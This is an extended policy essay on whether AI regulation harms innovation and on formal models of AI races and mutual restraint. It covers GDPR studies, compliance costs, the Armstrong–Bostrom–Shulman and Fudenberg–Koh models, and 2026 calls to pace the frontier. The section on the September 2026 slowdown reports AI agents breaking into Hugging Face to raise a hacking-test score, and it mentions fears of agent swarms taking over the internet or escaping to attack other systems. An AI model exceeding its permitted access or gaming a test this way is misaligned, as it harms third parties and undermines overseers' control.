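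Companies also had a clearer way to comply with pollution rules than they may have with AI rules. Meyers and de Streel point out that a rule can stimulate innovation only if companies have a credible way to develop or adopt an alternative. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and fit a filter, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a frontier model will behave safely. A rule that required such a guarantee would probably stop releases without leading anyone to invent a way to provide it. A rule that required specific tests or better protection of model weights would be more likely to work as Porter hoped.

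### French companies that stayed small

French labor law offers an unusually good test of regulation's effect on innovation, because many duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees. It must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) followed 182,347 French companies, nearly all of them small, between 1994 and 2007 and used patents to measure innovation. The share of companies with a patent rose with company size, except for a dip just below 50 employees.

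Companies just under the threshold might differ from others in some hidden way, so Aghion and colleagues also tested how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. Companies usually patented more about two years later. The increase was much smaller at those with 45 to 49 employees, apparently because a successful invention would have made them grow enough to face the new duties.

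To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they fitted a model of how companies grow and compete. They estimated that the burden was equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on the model as well as the data. Only incremental patents fell. Radical patents, which they identified by later citations or by the novelty of the text, did not, perhaps because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants to get well past it.

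This is strong evidence that companies react to regulatory thresholds, which many AI laws have. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the effect on frontier AI. The sample left out the largest French companies, the rules concerned employment, and frontier developers depend on the kind of radical innovation that the rules did not reduce.

### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer parallel to AI regulation because it governs software. The EU passed it in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. It restricts how companies may use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

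*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total, so the missing apps weren't all worthless. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, not counting the value of the added privacy.

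The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. GDPR applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it affected almost every app. Anything else that changed in the app store in mid-2018 could look like an effect of the law. A survey of 650 German developers provides some evidence that the law did play a part, since one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The survey covered only developers who were still in the market, so it missed any who had quit.

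Studies of venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, have a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European technology companies with those in the United States and elsewhere in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, the European companies got fewer investments and raised less money, with the largest effects on companies that were new, worked with data or sold to consumers.

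The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, an early version of the study estimated 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, which together would cut funding in half. But the same version estimated that total funding fell by $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million per week in each state and technology category, which is only 15%. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) gives a more recent figure, a 26% fall relative to the United States. All of these changes are relative, so an American boom could account for part of the gap.

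Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a more careful design in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* They compared data-heavy industries with others, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law. A general slump in Europe would affect both kinds of industry, so it should not distort the result. They found a 19.2% relative fall in investment rounds with American investors but no European ones. This is a narrower result than a fall in all investment, because some Americans may have kept investing alongside Europeans.

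Taken together, the studies make it hard to maintain that GDPR did no economic harm. They are most relevant to companies that build products with AI, because many of these are small, like the app developers, and handle personal data. They are a poor guide to the effects of regulation on frontier developers, which can afford lawyers and earn most of their money from sources other than targeted advertising. Laws may also differ in the kind of innovation they affect. Meyers and de Streel cite evidence that GDPR dampened radical innovation and moved resources toward incremental work, the reverse of what Aghion and colleagues found for French labor law. So it isn't safe to apply a percentage estimated for one law to another.

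### Is the choice between regulation and innovation false?

People who oppose AI rules often point to Europe, which has many technology laws and few large technology companies. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts both facts but denies that the laws explain the shortage of companies. In Bradford (2024), *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she reports that European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73% for American ones. She attributes the gap mainly to four other differences:

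- **A fragmented market.** A new company in the EU still faces obstacles when it tries to sell digital products across national borders, so it cannot grow as quickly as an American one.
- **Weak capital markets.** European companies have more trouble raising the money they need to expand.
- **Harsh bankruptcy law.** Failure costs a European founder more, which discourages risky ventures.
- **Migration policy.** The EU does less than the United States to attract and use foreign talent.

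Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when GDPR took effect, so that law cannot be the reason Europe failed to produce them. This timing supports Bradford, who concludes that the United States could have both ambitious technology rules and a leading industry, as long as it keeps its other strengths.

The best reply comes from the venture studies, which show that investment in European data-related companies fell relative to investment in American ones between 2017 and 2019. Europe's capital markets, bankruptcy law and migration policy changed little over that period, so they can't easily explain the fall. Bradford's four factors may account for most of the gap, with digital regulation widening it somewhat. A cost that an American company can absorb may also be too high for a European one with less capital and a smaller effective market.

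Meyers and de Streel add that Europe's rules have often spread abroad without creating strong European companies. Their project had support from Amazon, Microsoft and several European regulators. Lawmakers hoped GDPR would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but it did not. Where strict rules did help European companies, as in chemicals and green technology, those companies already had an advantage.

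Bradford's argument is stronger for the United States than for Europe. If innovation depends mostly on capital, talent and a large home market, a country with all three can regulate more than other countries can without slowing innovation much. But she defends regulation in general terms, and a badly designed approval process could cause months of delay even in a rich country.

### What the rules cost a frontier developer

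California and New York have both passed laws for frontier developers. The heavier duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Under California's SB 53, these companies must update a safety framework every year, send regulators quarterly summaries and report serious incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and is broadly similar, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

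The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The closest guide to developers' costs is an estimate for New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require of a frontier company. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart is a critic of the bill, and the estimates are for a June 2025 version that required outside audits and was stricter than the final law.

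Even the highest of these figures, 2,810 hours, would cost little compared with training a model. At $101 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California cost study, the work would cost about $283,000. At $395, the market rate that Rinehart gives for some software engineers, it would cost $1.1 million. *SB 53 FAQs* cites experts who put the cost of a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run costs $80 million, compliance adds between 0.4% and 1.4% to that cost. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1.1 million is about 0.2% of a year's sales, which gives it little reason to stay small as the French companies did.

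Answers from language models are weak evidence, and official estimates are not much better. The Commerce Department expected the reporting rule under Biden's executive order to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that this was far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, also quotes an executive at a payments company who expected costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure would be only about 1% of the cost of the $80 million run.

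The fullest estimate for Europe is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules, used the most demanding draft then under negotiation to produce an upper bound. That draft required developers of general-purpose models to test for risks with the help of independent experts, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system. The Future Society assumed that testing a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would take five extra staff three months, and that larger models would take longer.

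| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. Because that cost is largely fixed, the same duty costs the smallest of these developers about 19 times as much, relative to investment, as it costs the largest.

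The percentages look smaller than they should, however, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a company can reuse for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million, and compliance would be between 2% and 3% of that. The EU's final duties for such models, which have applied since August 2025, also differ from the 2023 draft. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that the code of practice that helps companies meet these duties contains no cost figure, only the statement that work on the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

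AI companies would do much of the work required by the EU's rules for general-purpose AI anyway. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, the strictest duties apply to only a handful of companies, and an industry body that includes the leading ones has acknowledged that the EU's code of practice largely matches existing best practice. The rules therefore add less cost but also less benefit, at least until a company is tempted to abandon those practices.

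### From a testing delay to a share of the lead

These sums suggest that money is a minor part of *d* for a frontier developer. Time could matter more. Suppose that a law requires *t* months of testing before release, and that the developer can do *p* months of it while it is still finishing the model or doing tests of its own. If the country's lead is *L* months, the share of the lead that it gives up is

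(*t* − *p*) / *L*

A regulatory delay of three weeks (0.7 months), after accounting for all overlap, would erase 10% of the average seven-month American lead that Epoch AI measured. It would erase 17% of a four-month lead and 8% of a nine-month lead.

This loss happens only once if the developer keeps building its next model during the tests. Every release then comes three weeks later, but the time between releases stays the same. The loss accumulates if each delay also holds up the start of the next model, for instance because the same engineers work on both. A developer that used to release a new generation every four months might then need 4.7. If its rival keeps the old pace, the developer loses about 1.8 months of lead each year, and a seven-month lead is gone in four years. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask which staff a test will occupy, as well as how long it will take.

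How long testing delays a release depends on when it starts and how many people do it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, The Future Society assumed 5.3 months of additional testing by five people. If that work started only when the model was finished, the delay would use up three quarters of a seven-month lead. But 25 people could do the same work in about a month for the same total salary, provided the tasks can be divided. A company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run can afford more testers, though it may have trouble finding them. Adding testers also wouldn't speed up some tests, such as watching how people use a model over several weeks.

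The calculation probably overstates the loss in two ways. It leaves out that a delay would also slow whatever part of China's progress derives from American models. It also leaves out that the American developer can use the finished model in its own research during the tests, and could share it with government agencies. However, a company that releases its product late loses revenue and feedback from users. This reasoning doesn't apply if a regulator blocks a model altogether, because the delay then has no fixed end. Blocking a model is worthwhile only if the danger is serious.

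California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose no waiting period. Under the RAISE Act, a developer may publish the required report on a new model the same day it releases the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These laws should therefore cause almost no delay for a company that prepares the report in time, which gives little support to the claim that such laws would make the United States lose the AI race with China. A licensing system with a long queue would delay releases more.

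### Rules for a few developers and rules for everyone

Critics of AI regulation often cite much larger costs, but many of those estimates are for a different kind of law. The RAISE Act doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, while other laws apply to any business that uses AI for certain purposes. For example, California's privacy rules now require a business to let people opt out when it uses automated systems for important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs or loans. AB 1018, a 2025 California bill, would regulate such systems more broadly. The state's water board warned that the bill could cover even Excel workbooks, according to *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025). The EU's AI Act also has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, and Germany's statistics office has estimated the cost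 of those duties.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Estimated cost for each company or system |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under Biden's order | At most 15 companies | 333 hours a year |
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | Frontier developers | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Companies with high-risk systems | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Up to 52,326 businesses | $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year |
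| AB 1018 | Businesses that use automated decisions | $2 million to $6 million over ten years |

The California opt-out rule costs each business less than the EU duties cost per system, but it covers so many businesses that the state's economists estimate a first-year total of $835 million. That is more than a thousand times the total for Biden's reporting rule, whose 5,000 hours would have cost all the companies together about $500,000 at the lawyers' rate.

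Some published totals for broad rules are doubtful. Rinehart puts the cost of the California opt-out rule at $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years, but the official figures he quotes, $835 million in the first year and then $125 million to $250 million a year, add up to only about $2 billion to $3 billion. A widely repeated estimate for the EU, that compliance could make up 17% of the total cost of an AI system, dates from 2021, before the EU had finished writing the law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites it. Applying that percentage to a frontier model would be a mistake, because The Future Society's estimate for such a model was below 1%.

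Broad rules can still be worth having. If a company rejects a job applicant because of a faulty program, the applicant is harmed however small the company is, and a rule that covered only frontier developers would not help. But broad rules bring back the problem that app developers had with GDPR, since small businesses have little revenue to pay a fixed cost. They are also more likely to slow the use of AI, which the White House has identified as the weak point in American leadership, than to delay the next frontier model.

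## How rivalry weakens safety effort, and whether restraint can be mutual

A developer with a close rival has a reason to cut precautions even where no law applies, because the rival can catch up while the developer runs tests. The developer can save some of that time by testing less. Researchers have used formal models to work out how much safety a developer will give up for this reason, and when two rivals could slow down together.

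### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later papers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race is over.

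A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. With *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability as well as its own. Let *D* be the leader's lead, the difference between the two capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but every precaution lowers its score. How many it can afford depends on what the rival would do:

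1. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the rival values that outcome at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival.
2. To win, the rival needs the higher score, so it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Winning is then worth almost *s* − *D*.
3. The rival stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *es* ≤ *D*.

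Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the most safety the leader can afford is

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. Three cases show how it behaves.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the second case, the rival could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival gains nothing by cutting safety. If the leader were any safer, the rival would overtake it. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level the leader can maintain without being overtaken, and a longer lead then lets it be completely safe.

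One unit of *D* is the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them saved a developer ten months (an invented figure), a seven-month lead would be *D* = 0.7 and a four-month lead *D* = 0.4. At full enmity, a leader could maintain 70% of complete safety with the longer lead and still stay ahead, but only 40% with the shorter one. The model therefore gives some support to people who want a long American lead for the sake of safety, provided the leader uses it to take precautions.

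Race framing weakens safety effort. When a government persuades its developers that a Chinese win would be a catastrophe, it raises *e*, the level of hostility between rivals, and a developer with the same lead then puts less effort into safety. Export controls may lengthen the lead but also deepen the hostility.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how dangerous such races are on average. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

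| Teams and enmity | No team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top two teams are usually closer together when five compete than when only two do, so the leader has less room for safety. Knowing a rival's position can also reduce safety, because a team that learns its rival is just behind will cut its precautions, a reaction it couldn't have if it didn't know the gap was narrow. If this holds for real developers, tests that measure how far China is behind could make an American developer less careful when the gap turns out to be small.

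The percentages are only illustrations, because nobody can measure enmity or put capability and safety on one scale. The formula *D*/*e* gives the best case, because lower safety levels can also be stable if both teams choose at the same moment. In the second case above, any level from 0.2 to 0.4 is stable. A leader whose rival is barely behind can't safely raise its level alone.

A bigger limitation is that the model assumes that the race ends and that each team chooses only once. American and Chinese developers have released one AI system after another and can respond to each other, and no release has yet ended the contest. The model also treats every precaution as a delay, although guarding an AI system's weights can protect a lead. And it leaves out teams hostile enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

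Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams as remedies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model, including its measure of enmity, to a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits. Such a promise could lower enmity by making a rival's win less harmful to the losers. It seems easier to arrange between companies than between governments that fear each other's armies.

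### Whether a shared danger stops the race

The models reach different conclusions about whether rivals would slow down out of self-interest if a disaster would hurt everyone. The main reason is that they use different assumptions about who suffers and whether one side's restraint affects the other.

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race between safe developers, who pay for precautions, and unsafe ones, who skip them and move faster. In the basic version of the model, an accident harms only the unsafe developer, so the risk discourages recklessness. The paper reports that its results also hold when accidents harm others.

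*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. Investors usually wait before making an irreversible decision that could go badly wrong, but in this model the shared danger gives neither side a reason to wait. A simplified calculation shows why. Let being first be worth *W*, being second be worth *B*, and the expected harm from a disaster be *H* for both sides, whoever launches first. Going first then yields *W* − *H* and going second yields *B* − *H*. The advantage of going first is

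(*W* − *H*) − (*B* − *H*) = *W* − *B*

and *H* has dropped out. However terrible the disaster, it gives neither side a reason to let the other go first. But the calculation takes for granted that the rival will launch anyway and with the same risk. If holding back makes the rival more likely to hold back, the harm no longer cancels.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, is against a country's own interest. They say people who favor racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They dispute this, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

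Even a weaker conclusion would change the problem. It would be enough for a country to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, as in the right-hand column:

| What happens | Rank in a prisoner's dilemma | Rank if racing alone is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The country races and its rival holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| The country holds back and its rival races | Worst | Worst |

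With the ranking on the right, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. A country that expects its rival to race will race too. The two governments could move from a race to mutual restraint by changing what they expect of each other, without changing their goals.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, gives conditions for each outcome. They model two companies and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety research keeps up with the best model. If the model gets ahead, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both companies' profits.

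A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. When the two are level and both race, their profits grow faster than if both keep pace with safety research. The difference is (1 − *g*)(α − β). Against this stands the rate at which disasters strike, λ, which is simplest to treat as constant. There are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays better than pacing, and neither company will stick to a slow pace.
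- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, a race and a joint slowdown are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a race in which everyone always goes flat out is no longer stable, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The danger rises as models pull further ahead of safety research, but its overall effect is equivalent to a constant λ of 0.9. Both companies would prefer to slow down together. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. So companies can keep racing even when they agree about the danger and would lose very little by slowing down.

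Faster safety research makes a joint slowdown easier. With a constant danger and *g* = 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company that keeps pace with safety research then gives up little growth. Public funding for this research could therefore help rivals restrain themselves before they sign any agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the companies only their profits. Companies that also cared about harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down. The model also has only two companies, and they agree about how dangerous AI is, while real companies disagree. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed the risks as overblown, according to Garekar. A developer that shared his view would think it was in the first of the three situations and race, whatever its rivals believed.

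*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind. Their taste for risk alone could not explain these choices. The participants did not answer to investors or voters, and their choices could not cause a real disaster, but the result fits the idea that a developer becomes careless partly because it expects others to be.

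### What each side would have to see

Restraint is conditional when each side promises to hold back only as long as the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, both companies keep pace with safety research, and if either one speeds up, both race from then on. The threat to race is believable in the middle range of danger because racing is stable there too, meaning that once one company races, the other's best response is to race.

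The threat works only if the companies discover cheating soon enough. A company usually develops an AI model internally before releasing it, so a cheat can build a lead that its rival can't see. With the parameters of the example above and a constant danger of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay in detection is 0.61 units of the mathematical model's abstract time. If the danger falls to 0.6, the limit is only 0.09, so the companies have to detect cheating faster when AI seems less dangerous. Above the upper boundary, a joint slowdown can survive any delay.

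Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. These results are compatible because the effect of information depends on whether competitors can respond to each other. In a race where each team chooses once, knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. When companies can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. Greater transparency is therefore safest when it comes with an agreement on how to use the information.

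To verify a slowdown, inspectors would have to see internal models, planned training runs and how much of the research AI is doing, as well as released models. Within one country, outside evaluators could work inside the companies. Rival countries would each have to let foreigners, or a body that both trust, into laboratories whose secrets they consider vital to their security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Racing can therefore destroy the openness and cooperation that both countries would need to end the race.

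Resuming the race punishes the side that cheated, but it also exposes the side that kept its promise to the same danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that other researchers have proposed a harsher punishment, in which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centers. This threat might deter cheating, but a false alarm could start an armed conflict.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

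Several AI companies took up the idea of a joint slowdown in 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to improve their score on a hacking test. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pace of development might have to slow while society adapted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed it, by Fudenberg and Koh's count, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need.

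On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay with a similar title. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what groups of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He proposes three steps:

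1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

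*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's call. President Trump rejected it the next day.

In the models' terms, the first step concerns what rivals can observe. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with their own offices, access badges and company laptops, and reports that Altman promised to admit them to OpenAI too. These evaluators could see an internal model months before its release. But a company can begin this step alone only because it does not have to slow down. A company that took the second step alone could fall behind, and Amodei made no similar unilateral commitment to it in September.

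Amodei proposed several levels of agreement with China. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and the hardest would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. He compared this last agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why a partial limit could be worth having. But this limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because satellites that can photograph silos can't show how quickly a model is improving inside a data center.

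In November, Amodei (2026) developed the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. By then, evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House accord had recommended similar steps to the industry. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He therefore wants to keep export controls while negotiating with China, but doing both may be difficult if Beijing sees the controls as evidence that Washington wants to win.

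### Competition law

American antitrust law generally lets each company decide for itself how fast to develop its products, but an agreement between competitors to slow down can be illegal. In answer to the companies, David Sacks suggested that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it", the Associated Press reported. That answer is incomplete because a binding agreement might get them sued, and the models suggest that rivalry discourages each company from holding back alone.

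Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought companies could work on safety without waiting for one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

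The subscribers' complaint is understandable, since customers who pay for better models lose something if the companies jointly delay them. But public statements may not amount to an agreement, because four executives who say similar things may have reached the same conclusion independently. A written pact on training speed would be much easier to challenge.

An antitrust waiver could protect honest safety talks, but it could also give competitors cover to fix prices or divide markets. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports. It would probably give less protection to an agreement to slow development, because customers could still sue. A law that set the same limit for everyone would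 avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey a statute don't need to make an agreement with one another. So companies that want a joint slowdown may need the kind of regulation that opponents say would make the country lose the AI race.

### Whether the calls serve the leading companies

Critics suspect that a company in the lead wants to stop the race while it is winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself. Sacks thought the companies wanted to hold back newer competitors. He also suspected that they feared lawsuits, because a company could be liable if its AI enabled a damaging cyberattack.

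Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He believes a successful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract the same staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

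Whether a proposed rule would work depends more on its design than on the motives of the company proposing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a joint slowdown, the leader waits at the safe limit while the company behind it keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader loses its advantage. A rule that applied only to models at the frontier would have a similar effect, because smaller competitors could keep developing at full speed until they reached it. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve the leader's advantage, and one with high fixed costs would enlarge it.

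By this test, embedded evaluators at frontier companies are unlikely to harm newcomers much. Speed limits are harder to judge until someone specifies the level at which they start. Karpf's question of who should set the pace is also unanswered. If a company chooses and pays its evaluators and can dismiss them, a rival has little reason to trust their reports. A government that wanted mutual restraint would therefore have to guarantee the evaluators' independence.

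### Agreements between governments

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published almost the same text, but the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

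Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the incident channel in talks before the summit. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.

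The channel could be useful if an AI agent escaped from one country's systems and attacked the other's, because a quick explanation might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The channel could also lower enmity a little by giving officials practice in dealing with each other. But Fudenberg and Koh's version of mutual restraint requires each government to be able to see whether the other has slowed down, and the agreed text doesn't make that possible because it neither limits development nor allows inspections.

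A smaller group went slightly further on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

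The companies that signed could share warnings and learn from each other's tests without slowing down much. An agreement to slow down would be more fragile if other companies stayed out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of its nearest rival, and that rival may be a frontier developer outside the agreement. Google had supported Amodei's call through Hassabis two months earlier but did not sign, so a company that endorses a slower pace in general may still not sign a particular text.

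Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. An independent body might be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept than inspectors from the other side. But it could verify restraint only in countries that let it in, and most frontier developers are in the two countries that stayed out of the Paris Call.

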